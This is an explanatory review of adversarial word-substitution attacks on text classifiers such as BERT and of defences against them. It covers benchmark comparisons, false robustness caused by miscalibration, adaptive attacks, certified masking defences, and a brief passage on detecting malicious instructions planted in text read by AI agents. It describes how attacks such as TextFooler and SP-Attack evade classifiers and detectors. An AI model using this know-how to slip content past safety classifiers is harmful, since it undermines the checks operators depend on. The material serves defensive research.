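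RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler was 37.9% on AG News but 22.0% on IMDB film reviews, where its accuracy under BERT-Attack was 36.0%. RanMASK combined far fewer masked copies of each review than of each news item, but this is unlikely to fully explain its lower accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, because SAFER had the same reduction in copies and did well there. The share of words masked matters too. The AG News figure comes from a version that hides 90% of the words in each copy. When Li and colleagues hid only 5%, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.5%, close to that of undefended BERT.

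Some gaps in the table are too small to mean anything. With 1,000 texts, chance alone can move a figure near 40% by about three points either way. InfoBERT, SAFER, FreeLB and TA-VAT are within a point of each other on AG News under TextFooler, so their order there is arbitrary. FreeLB++'s lead of 1.4 points over SAFER under BERT-Attack on IMDB could also be due to chance, but its lead of almost 13 points over augmentation under TextFooler on AG News is too large to be explained that way.

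The defences also differ in how many queries an attack takes. On IMDB, TextFooler used an average of 488 queries per review against undefended BERT, 1,026 against FreeLB++ and 1,702 against SAFER. An operator who blocks accounts after too many similar requests might therefore prefer SAFER, even though it was less accurate than FreeLB++.

### How FreeLB++ searches further

FreeLB and its relatives build up the shift $\delta$ in the embeddings from steps of length $\alpha$, and pull it back whenever it becomes longer than $\epsilon$. FreeLB++ never pulls it back. If $\delta_t$ is the shift after $t$ steps, the next step can lengthen it by at most $\alpha$:

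$$\|\delta_{t+1}\| \leq \|\delta_t\| + \alpha$$

Applying this repeatedly, and assuming that the first shift is no longer than $\alpha$, gives

$$\|\delta_t\| \leq \|\delta_1\| + (t-1)\alpha \leq t\alpha$$

The number of steps times the step length therefore limits the size of the search region. Five steps of 0.03 reach at most 0.15 from the starting point, and thirty reach at most 0.9. A path that changes direction ends up closer to where it began.

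Researchers often set the limit $\epsilon$ to a very small value such as 0.01, and extra steps then can't take the search any further. Li and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 43.6% and then 45.2% for PGD, and from 30.5% to 36.1% and then 45.8% for FreeLB. Removing the limit gave exactly the same results as setting it to 1, as expected if the steps add up to less than 1.

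The wider search didn't help against every attack. Under BERT-Attack, PGD rose from 31.5% to 45.3%, but FreeLB fell from 43.6% to 42.5%. This is consistent with FreeLB++ ranking in the middle under BERT-Attack on AG News.

These figures also cast doubt on the main ranking. PGD came last under TextFooler on AG News with 24.8%, but with a looser limit it reached 45.2%, which would have put it second. Li and colleagues took the older defences' settings from the original papers but chose the number of steps for FreeLB++ themselves. Other defences might also have scored higher if Li and colleagues had tuned them too.

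After removing the limit, Li and colleagues varied the number of steps. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both FreeLB++ and the unlimited version of PGD. Accuracy under attack peaked later, at about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD. They suggest that too few steps cover too little of the embedding space to prepare the classifier for a strong attack, while too many reach points that no longer resemble the original text, and training on those points does harm. The main comparison used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, so defenders may have to tune the number again for new data.

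### A wider benchmark with different winners

Wang and Lin thought two datasets and a set of defences from before 2021 were too narrow a basis for comparing defences. They tested seven existing defences and their own variant, TTSO++, on six datasets, and attacked the full test sets instead of samples. SST-2 and MR contain single sentences from film reviews. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same, and in SciTail whether one sentence follows from another. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. For the first four datasets, they used BERT, two of its successors (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and BGE-M3, a newer embedding model about five times BERT's size.

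The results for BERT on SST-2, in per cent, were as follows.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 | 6.59 | 28.08 |
| PGD | 92.64 | 8.73 | 34.27 |
| FreeLB | 91.98 | 8.57 | 31.80 |
| TA-VAT | 92.64 | 10.71 | 34.32 |
| Flooding-X | 89.84 | 11.64 | 30.37 |
| Standard label smoothing | 91.76 | 12.25 | 39.21 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21 | 15.54 | 39.37 |
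| TTSO | 91.71 | 41.63 | 50.85 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76 | 43.27 | 53.27 |

Standard label smoothing spreads a little of the training target's probability over all the classes, while adversarial label smoothing gives that share to the class with the lowest predicted probability. Both helped somewhat. The two temperature-based methods, TTSO and TTSO++, helped much more, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

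The pattern was the same on the other encoders. Under TextFooler attacks on SST-2, TTSO++ raised accuracy from 7.8% to 48.9% with RoBERTa, from 8.6% to 56.1% with DeBERTa and from 6.6% to 47.6% with BGE-M3. Training RoBERTa on SST-2 with TTSO++ took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 6.3 times for PGD.

The lead was much smaller on tasks where undefended models already resisted the attack. On SciTail, undefended BERT kept 44.5% under TextFooler. TTSO++ raised this to 54.5%, and TA-VAT reached 52.2%, slightly above plain TTSO. On SIQA, undefended RoBERTa kept 58.0%, compared with 59.2% for TTSO, 62.3% for TA-VAT and 63.0% for TTSO++. The very large gains all came from tasks where TextFooler had reduced the undefended model to below 10%.

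### Why the two benchmarks disagree

No benchmark compared FreeLB++ with the temperature methods. Researchers had not yet proposed training-time temperature scaling as a defence for text classifiers in 2021, and Wang and Lin left out FreeLB++. They restricted their benchmark to defences that need no synonym list and work with any architecture, which excluded SAFER, DNE and ASCC. They also left out RanMASK, although it meets both conditions according to Li and colleagues.

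Wang and Lin did include FreeLB, with 5 steps of length 0.03 and a starting shift of about 0.05. By the bound above, the shift could reach at most about 0.2, so their limit $\epsilon$ of 1 never restricted it. Their FreeLB was in effect FreeLB++ with a very short search, and its 8.57% on SST-2 is therefore weak evidence of how FreeLB++ would do with 30 steps.

The attacks also had different limits. Li and colleagues capped the number of words changed and queries made, while Wang and Lin used the TextAttack library's default settings, and the original TextFooler doesn't cap the share of words changed. Under TextFooler, the three defences tested in both benchmarks (PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT) added 16 to 19 points on IMDB and 6 to 13 on AG News in the earlier benchmark, but only 2 to 4 on SST-2 in the later one. Because the limits, texts and training settings all changed together, we can't tell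 how much of the difference each one caused.

Attacks with the same name may differ between benchmarks. Li and colleagues' version of TextBugger used 321 queries per text against undefended BERT on AG News, about as many as TextFooler. In Wang and Lin's test on SST-2, TextBugger used 41 and TextFooler 90. TextBugger was stronger than TextFooler on IMDB in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where it left undefended BERT with 5.3% accuracy, but much weaker than TextFooler in Wang and Lin's.

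A more serious question about the 2025 winners concerns TTSO, which comes from *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024). Raina, Tan and colleagues warn that extreme confidence scores can mislead an attack's search without making the classifier more robust, and they urge testers to recalibrate the classifier's confidence before attacking it. Wang and Lin cite this warning and credit TTSO with overcoming the problem, but they describe no recalibration in their own tests.

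A rough comparison suggests that the omission matters. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at a high temperature on the same film reviews that Wang and Lin call MR, then recalibrated it before running TextFooler. Accuracy under attack rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, a gain of 8 points. Wang and Lin report that TTSO raised DeBERTa's accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of 38 points. The studies used different training temperatures (200 and 10) and their undefended models started from different accuracies, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure false robustness. But it is large enough that TTSO's first place should count as provisional until someone repeats the benchmark with recalibration.

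### PuRE: removing the dominant direction

Wang and Lin also co-wrote *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, which introduces PuRE, a defence that works on the vectors the classifier's last layer produces for the words of a text. PuRE needs neither attacked texts nor embedding shifts.

Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for the largest part of $X$. PuRE then subtracts each word's component along that direction:

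$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

Common words such as "the" tend to line up with this direction. PuRE removes it, which spreads the vectors more evenly, on the expectation that this leaves an attacker fewer weak spots. A further step with no trainable parameters mixes information between the words. The classifier then averages the vectors and trains on clean texts as usual.

PuRE raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 6.3% to 30.4% under TextFooler, from 30.4% to 47.2% under TextBugger, and from 13.8% to 36.0% under PWWS. Accuracy on unattacked text fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. The best of the nine rival defences under TextFooler, adversarial label smoothing, reached 18.1%. The comparison leaves out TTSO, which scored 41.6% in Wang and Lin's nearly identical test, though without recalibration.

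SAFER, one of the nine rivals, had come second under every attack on IMDB in 2021. Here its accuracy under TextFooler was only 7.6%, little more than that of undefended BERT. With shorter sentences and an attacker using the library's default limits, SAFER lost nearly all of the advantage it had shown on long reviews.

Part of PuRE's gain depends on its use of a randomised method to estimate $v_1$, which saves time. When its inventors used the exact calculation instead, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where undefended BERT scored 2.3%. They speculate that unpredictable calculations make it harder for an attacker to craft an effective edit. If so, some of the measured protection comes from noise in the outputs that guide the attacker's search, and an attacker might remove that protection by repeating each query and averaging the outputs.

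How well PuRE works also depends on the kind of model. On Qwen2.5, a generative model, it raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing the top three directions instead of one raised accuracy to 13.2%, and removing five raised it to 13.7% but cut clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. Generative models may spread the dominant information over several directions, so removing only one would not remove all of it.

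### Defensive Dual Masking: hiding suspicious words

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the highest figures in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*. Their method hides the words that an attacker has probably changed. During training, they add mask markers to the front of each text, equal to about 20% of its length, so that the classifier gets used to them. In each new text, they mask the 20% of words that are rarest in the training data. This works because attackers tend to swap common words for rarer ones. Unlike RanMASK, the method needs only one masked copy of each text.

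With BERT on AG News, the method had 92.8% accuracy on clean text, 82.3% under TextFooler and 83.6% under BERT-Attack. Under the same two attacks, it kept 76.3% and 79.6% on IMDB, and 63.3% and 70.3% on SST-2. Accuracy under attack was higher where the method's frequency rule spotted more of the altered words. Under TextFooler, the rule caught 92% of them on AG News but only 69% on SST-2 and 63% on MR, where accuracy under attack was 55.2%.

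The 82.3% on AG News can't be compared directly with FreeLB++'s 51.5%, because the two numbers come from different tests. Yang and colleagues copied most of their rivals' figures from earlier papers, each with its own limits on the attacker. Their table gives InfoBERT 80.7% under BERT-Attack on AG News, whereas Li and colleagues measured 42.4%. Under TextFooler on SST-2, InfoBERT has 43.1% in the same table and 8.3% in the PuRE comparison. These gaps between tests of the same defence are larger than most of the differences between defences.

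It is also unclear whether the attacker could respond to the masking. Yang and colleagues tested on 1,000 texts "that were successfully attacked". They also tried three ways of spotting altered words, and in 15 of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset, the total number of altered words was practically the same for all three. An attacker who searched afresh against each version would be unlikely to change the same number of words every time, so the researchers probably produced the altered texts once and reused them. If so, the figures show how well the defence repairs texts written to fool another classifier. That is easier than withstanding an attacker who queries the defended classifier and learns that it doesn't mask common synonyms.

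### New defences, old attacks

The main results in these four comparisons all come from TextFooler and four related attacks, none newer than 2020. The PuRE paper lists the lack of newer attacks among its limitations. A defence from 2025 may therefore score well mainly because its designers had five years to study these attacks.

Yang and colleagues also tested defences against SemAttack, a 2022 attack that edits text using typos, dictionary-based replacements and words that fit the context. They let it change at most five words per text and required the edited version to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. Defensive Dual Masking averaged 61.7% across the four datasets under SemAttack, compared with 74.0% under the four older attacks. It still did better than label smoothing (54.2%) and an earlier masking defence from the same group (54.8%).

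## When is measured robustness false?

Measured robustness is false when an attack fails only because its search missed edits within its budget that would fool the classifier. Accuracy under attack doesn't distinguish this from a case where no such edits exist. A defence can cause these misses by hiding the changes in class probabilities that TextFooler and similar attacks use to guide their search. An attacker who searches differently may still find those edits.

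### A worked case with two classes

Suppose a classifier gives a text logits of 4 and 0, which the softmax function turns into 98.2% confidence in the first class. An edit to one word lowers the 4 to 3, and confidence falls to 95.3%. The label hasn't changed, but the attacker can tell from the drop that this word matters, and a few more such edits could change the label.

Now suppose the operator divides both logits by a temperature of 0.1 before the softmax. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the logits and the temperature $T$:

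$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

At $T = 0.1$, the confidence is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ below 1 before the edit and $9 \times 10^{-14}$ below 1 after it. Both confidences round to exactly 1 in the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, so the attacker sees no change and has no reason to keep the edit. But the predicted class depends only on which logit is larger, and dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change that, so every edit that fooled the original classifier still fools this one.

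A very high temperature also hides the signal. At $T = 10{,}000$, the two confidences are 50.01% and 50.0075%, which become equal when rounded to one decimal place. Without rounding, an attacker could still rank edits correctly at any temperature when there are two classes, so the protection in this example comes entirely from rounding.

### How Raina and colleagues produced the illusion

Raina and colleagues showed that extreme miscalibration, where a classifier's confidence is far higher or far lower than its accuracy, can make a text classifier look robust. They call this an "illusion of robustness".

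Their main experiments used DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of short film reviews that other papers call MR. They repeated the tests with BERT and RoBERTa, and on AG News and tweets each labelled with one of six emotions. They attacked the models with TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug and BAE, using the TextAttack library's default settings.

In the simplest test, changing only the temperature of an ordinary DeBERTa at inference raised its measured accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the change didn't alter the label it gave to any text.

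Extreme confidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed it in DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training borrowed from image research, and traced it to gradient normalisation. Training adjusts a network's parameters along the gradient of the loss, and gradient normalisation rescales that gradient to the same length every time. Gradients normally shrink as the classifier fits its training texts, so full-length steps probably keep pushing the logits apart long after the predicted labels are correct. When the researchers replaced normalisation with the more common practice of shortening only very long gradients, average confidence on clean texts fell from 99.97% to 97.2%. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training, with no defence, was enough to create the illusion of robustness.

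The table gives results for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, in per cent. The last two columns show accuracy after each of the two corrections described below.

| Classifier | Average confidence on clean texts | Accuracy under TextFooler | After calibration | After temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | |
| Same, very low temperature at use | 99.98 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
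| Same, very high temperature at use | 50.00007 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 47.2 | 18.8 | |
| DDi-AT | 99.97 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 99.96 | 58.0 | 17.7 | |

The false gain in robustness varied with the data and the attack. On AG News, a very low temperature raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%, while on the tweets it rose only from 5.8% to 16.6%. On Rotten Tomatoes, the gain was much smaller under BAE than under TextFooler, with accuracy under BAE rising from 31.4% to 37.7%. BERT and RoBERTa showed the same pattern.

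Raina and colleagues also tested their explanation for why the attacks failed. They compared the word rankings that TextFooler and PWWS each produced for the ordinary classifier and for its overconfident copy. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The two classifiers make the same decisions, so the same words matter in both, but the attacks on the copy were mostly editing the wrong ones.

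Miscalibration inflates the measured robustness of only some defences. Without gradient normalisation, PGD scored 19.9% under TextFooler both before and after calibration, and the scores of FreeLB and ASCC hardly changed. The gains of these three defences over ordinary training were small or absent.

### Two ways to correct for it

Both corrections find a temperature that makes the scores informative again. The tester divides the logits by this temperature, runs the attack on the adjusted copy, and then tries the resulting texts on the original classifier. Any text that the adjusted copy misclassifies also works against the original, because the two always predict the same class.

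The simpler correction is ordinary calibration. The tester takes a set of labelled texts $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and chooses the temperature that makes those labels most probable:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log P(y_i \mid x_i; T)$$

This needs only the logits for unmodified texts. It removed almost all of the illusion of robustness in the overconfident classifiers, but none of it in the underconfident one. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find for an underconfident classifier because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas for an overconfident one it can be any number above 1.

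Their other correction searches for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage. If $\tilde{x}_j(T)$ is the text that an attack produces from $x_j$ at temperature $T$, the tester minimises accuracy under attack directly:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{I}\{f(\tilde{x}_j(T)) = y_j\}$$

Here $J$ is the number of texts and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the classifier $f$ is still right and 0 if not. Accuracy is high at both extremes of temperature and low in between, so a standard search for a minimum works well. Raina and colleagues used DeepWordBug to find the temperature, and the same temperature made the other attacks effective again. The underconfident classifier's accuracy fell back to 17.8% under TextFooler. The drawback is that every temperature the search tries requires another run of the attack.

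The effect of calibration depends on the method. Platt scaling, which adjusts the logits with more parameters than a single temperature, left the overconfident classifier's accuracy under TextFooler at 34.6%, with large differences between training runs. It raised the underconfident classifier's accuracy to 70.3%, making the illusion of robustness much worse.

### What survives when the temperature is raised in training

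TTSO, Raina and colleagues' method that did very well in Wang and Lin's benchmark, raises the temperature only during training. This brings the probabilities closer together, so the network must produce logits that are further apart to reduce the loss.

This defence risks creating false robustness. Suppose ordinary training would have produced logits $z$. If training divides the logits by $T$, a network that produces $Tz$ gets exactly the same loss. Once that division stops, its probabilities are those of the ordinary classifier at a temperature of $1/T$, as in the worked case above, where $T = 10$. A network could therefore satisfy the new training objective just by scaling up its logits, without making its decisions any more robust.

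On Rotten Tomatoes, most of the apparent gain from training at a high temperature seems to be false. DeBERTa trained at a temperature of 200 scored 56.6% under TextFooler before calibration and 26.8% after it. The same model trained at a temperature of 1 scored 18.8%, so about 8 of the apparent 38 points remained after calibration. The calibrated gains were 10 points under PWWS, 14 under DeepWordBug and 3 under BAE, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Combining the high temperature with PGD, FreeLB or ASCC also raised calibrated accuracy under TextFooler, by 6 to 12 points.

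The remaining gain lacks a good explanation. Raina and colleagues suggest that wider gaps between logits make it harder for an edit to change the label, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work. Wider gaps can't be enough by themselves, because multiplying all the logits by a constant also multiplies the effect of every edit.

The gain also does not appear in every setting. With all 96,000 AG News training texts, raising the temperature from 1 to 20 lowered calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only 10,000, the same change raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. On the tweets, a temperature of 20 made almost no difference. A temperature of 200 raised accuracy under attack from 6.5% to 11.8%, but cut clean accuracy from 92.7% to 85.7%.

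Raina and colleagues also tested the same film reviews at the training temperature of 10 that Wang and Lin used. They measured 23.2% after calibration, a gain of 4 points. Wang and Lin, who described no calibration, found a gain of 38 points. The two groups trained their models differently, so the smaller gain isn't an exact correction of Wang and Lin's result, but most of TTSO's lead in the benchmark is probably false.

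### Counting votes instead of averaging logits

The way a defence combines predictions can also hide its scores. SAFER and RanMASK can either average the logits across altered copies of the input or take a vote. Li and colleagues tried both methods on AG News. Clean accuracy was the same, but accuracy under TextFooler was very different.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler, logits averaged | Under TextFooler, votes counted |
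|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Suppose an edit lowers the gap between two logits from 3 to 1 in each of 100 copies. If the defence averages the logits, the attacker sees confidence fall from 95% to 73%, but if the copies vote, the result stays 100 to 0. When no replacement lowers the score, a greedy attacker moves on to the next word.

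This would also explain why voting helped least when RanMASK hid 90% of the words. Copies with so little text left are likely to disagree more often, so the vote count changes more and the attacker can use those changes to guide the attack. When RanMASK hid only 5% of the words, nearly all of its apparent protection came from counting votes.

Li and colleagues take this result to mean that voting is a real obstacle to score-based attackers, because it forces them to work almost as if they could see only the label. The researchers expect voting to improve defences greatly in practice. But they also think it may be unfair to compare voting defences with others, because the literature had no effective attack on voting. They therefore recommend averaging logits instead of voting when researchers want to show that a new defence works.

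The 78.6% is a fair estimate of how SAFER would do against someone who runs TextFooler unchanged, but it is much less informative about other attackers. Hard-label attacks don't need scores, but Li and colleagues didn't run one against the voting versions. The random copies might slow such an attack, since the same text can get different labels on different tries. Calibration can't show how SAFER would do against other attackers either, because no temperature can recover a signal from a vote that stays at 100 to 0.

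### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers had already met this problem in image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, through steps with no usable slope, random changes to the input, or computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each original paper had set. The two they couldn't weaken were both forms of adversarial training.

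One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The inventors' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. When the inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding, because the classifier had been trained against a weaker attack.

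These were adaptive attacks, which Athalye and colleagues define as attacks built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works and no restrictions beyond those in the threat model. They argue that anyone proposing a defence must attempt one, because a single successful attack is enough to refute the defence, while the defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

Most researchers on image defences soon adopted the principle, but their tests were often still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to about that of an undefended model. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting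 it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own and used only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

Their conclusion implies that calibration is only a limited test of a text classifier's robustness. Calibration is an adaptive attack that takes little compute, but it targets one weakness, so a defence that withstands it may still mask errors in some other way.

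Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is blocking the search instead of removing the errors:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attackers without access to gradients do better than those with it.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a guided search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.

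Raina and colleagues report a case that resembles the second sign. A classifier defended with DDi-AT kept 66.7% accuracy when DeepWordBug attacked it directly, but only 48.5% on texts that DeepWordBug had built to fool an ordinary DeBERTa, without querying the defended classifier. Calibration brought accuracy down to 22.9%, so the transferred texts had exposed only part of the weakness.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the list misses some cases, particularly among image defences that add random noise inside the network.

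### Recent tests of text classifiers and detectors

Many tests of text defences still use attacks that the defender knows in advance. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports a competition to build detectors of machine-written text, including text altered to avoid detection. The entrants knew which alterations to expect and had the code that produced them. The two winning teams caught 97.7% of the machine-written texts. The organisers conclude that classifiers can do quite well against a finite set of known attacks. Some alterations that work on an unprepared detector, such as extra spaces or missing articles, were easy to counter. Paraphrases and synonyms remained difficult even with the code available, as did look-alike letters unless the detector first converted them to normal ones. The competition did not test attacks adapted to the finished detectors.

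Detectors do worse when attackers adapt to them. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) introduces CAD, a detector that looks for harmful instructions in text that an AI agent reads during a task. The researchers tested CAD on two benchmarks, and on both it did clearly worse against adaptive attacks than against a fixed set. Some rival defences that act on the whole agent system seemed to hold up better, but on one benchmark they blocked so much harmless work that the agent became far less useful.

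The same study also found that training CAD on attacks that a language model had simply paraphrased made it much more resistant to the stronger adaptive attacks, which were not in its training data. On one benchmark, the success rate of adaptive attacks could fall below 10% with little loss of usefulness. Adaptive testing can therefore also show that a defence works.

An attacker can also adapt by choosing a different goal, such as causing false alarms. An attack of this kind in *RedHerring Attack* lowered the accuracy of three published detectors by an average of 39, 61 and 36 percentage points. Tests that only tried to fool the classifier would have missed this weakness. The researchers also propose an initial remedy that uses the classifier's confidence and requires no retraining. It presumably works only if that confidence is still informative. In experiments by Raina and colleagues,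 an ordinary DeBERTa averaged 97.1% confidence on clean texts and 86.0% on texts edited by PWWS, but DDi-AT stayed above 99.9% on both.

### Does full knowledge overstate the threat?

Defenders can reply that few real attackers know as much as the attacker in an adaptive test. Someone trying to get a message past a spam filter rarely has its parameters or logits, and may not know that a defence exists. If a service rounds its confidence scores to whole percentages, the attacker doesn't get the detail needed for calibration. Adapting to a defence can also expose the attacker. Raina and colleagues note that their temperature search would send a commercial service many similar queries, which the service might detect and block. Even Athalye and colleagues accept that one image defence they broke may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it processes its input.

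They nevertheless argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send it queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. If attacking one defence takes ten seconds and attacking another takes one, they don't count the first as more robust. An operator may still value the delay, but nobody should report it as a gain in the classifier's own robustness.

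Overconfidence is a weak defence even from the operator's point of view. An attacker who sees only labels gets the same answers from the ordinary classifier and its overconfident copy, so a hard-label attack works equally well against both. The distorted scores stop only attackers who use them without correcting the distortion, and the operator could deny those attackers the same information by not publishing scores.

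## How does protection change as more of the text may be altered?

Each measurement of accuracy under attack is one point on a curve that plots accuracy against the number of words the attacker may change. Let $R(d)$ be the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly however the attacker changes up to $d$ words. $R(0)$ is clean accuracy, and $R(d)$ cannot rise as $d$ grows, because an attacker who may change five words can still change only two. Computing $R(d)$ exactly would mean trying every permitted edit. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the permitted rewordings of IMDB reviews when each word had at most eight synonyms, and the median review had $10^{31}$.

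Researchers therefore approach $R(d)$ from two sides. An attack can miss edits that would have worked, so measured accuracy is never below $R(d)$. A certified defence can fail to prove that a text is safe even when it is, so certified accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and with a proof, is never above it:

$$\text{certified}(d) \;\leq\; R(d) \;\leq\; \text{measured}(d)$$

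This holds only if the attack and the proof allow exactly the same edits.

Which of two classifiers is more accurate can depend on how much of the text an attack may alter. Jia and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT, on IMDB, once with ordinary training and once with robust training. The ordinary network got 89% of clean reviews right and the robust one 81%. When a genetic attack could replace every word that had a synonym, the ordinary network got 7.9% right and the robust one 75.0%. The ordinary network could still be more accurate if an attack were limited to very few words.

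Against the robust network, the genetic attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed, so nearly all the loss of accuracy came from the first few changes. By contrast, a third network, which Jia and colleagues trained on randomly reworded reviews, still made errors when the attack changed many words at once, and its accuracy ended at 35.2%.

### One changed word

The smallest useful budget is a single word. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measure how much damage each word $w$ in a classifier's vocabulary $V$ can do. They take the texts that the classifier gets right, put $w$ in place of each word in turn, and record the share of texts whose label changes for at least one position. They call this share $\kappa(w)$. The classifier's single-word robustness is then the share of all pairs of text and word for which no position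 works:

$$\text{single-word robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

An undefended BERT had a single-word robustness of 90.9% on AG News, which took 197 hours to compute by brute force on one graphics processor. Even at this level, some 2,700 of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary could change the label of an average text, and an attacker needs only one. On the MR film reviews, single-word robustness was 83.8%.

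These counts include edits that would also change the label a human reader would give. Xu and colleagues therefore also built SP-Attack, which tries the 50 most damaging words at every position and succeeds only if the edited text scores above 0.8 for similarity to the original. It succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR texts. Human judges found that the edits preserved the original label in 87% and 93% of cases, respectively.

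The same BERT looks much safer against TextFooler when only one word may be changed. TextFooler succeeded on 65.2% of the AG News texts it attempted, but only 17.0% of those successes, or about 11% of attempted texts, changed a single word. If only those one-word successes counted, BERT would keep an accuracy of 83%, compared with 16% under SP-Attack. The comparison is a little unfair to TextFooler, which looks only for synonyms and wasn't designed to stop at one word. SP-Attack also needs the classifier's gradients to find the damaging words in advance, although an insider could leak the list to people without that access.

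SP-Defense, by Xu and colleagues, retrains the classifier on texts with one replaced word. It picks some replacements by gradient, some at random, and some from words that are much more common in other classes. The results for BERT, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | Single-word robustness on test texts | Success rate of SP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7 → 94.3 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 82.7 → 33.7 |
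| MR | 87.7 → 87.5 | 77.2 → 83.1 | 93.5 → 61.8 |
| SST-2 | 80.6 → 79.3 | 76.6 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 94.5 → 93.7 | 71.4 → 92.5 | 92.1 → 64.4 |

SP-Defense raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 16% to 63% on AG News and from 6% to 33% on MR. That is a large gain with almost no downside, but changing one word still fools the classifier on most MR reviews. Part of the protection is specific to the training texts. Single-word robustness on MR was 99.8% on those texts, compared with 83.1% on new reviews. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the attack's success rate on MR didn't fall at all.

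The defence also helped when attackers could change more words. The attack success rate fell in 20 of the 24 combinations of four datasets, two models and three ordinary attacks.

### What random masking guarantees

A guarantee for several words needs a different idea. RanMASK, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, classifies many copies of a text with most of the words masked. Take an average AG News item of 44 words and mask all but 4 in each copy. If the attacker has altered $d$ words, the chance that a copy shows none of them is

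$$1 - \Delta = \binom{44-d}{4} \Big/ \binom{44}{4}$$

Each copy masks 40 of the 44 positions, so the chance that it masks a single altered word is 40/44. The chance that it masks both of two altered words is 40/44 × 39/43, and so on.

| Altered words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that show none of them | 91% | 82% | 75% | 67% | 61% | 54% | 49% | 23% |

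A copy that shows no altered word is identical to a copy of the original text with the same positions masked, so the classifier has to give both the same label. The attacker can influence only the other copies, whose share is $\Delta$. Let $p$ be the share of the original text's copies that vote for the correct class. Even if every copy with a visible altered word voted for one wrong class, the correct class would keep at least $p - \Delta$ of the votes. The majority therefore cannot change as long as

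$$p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

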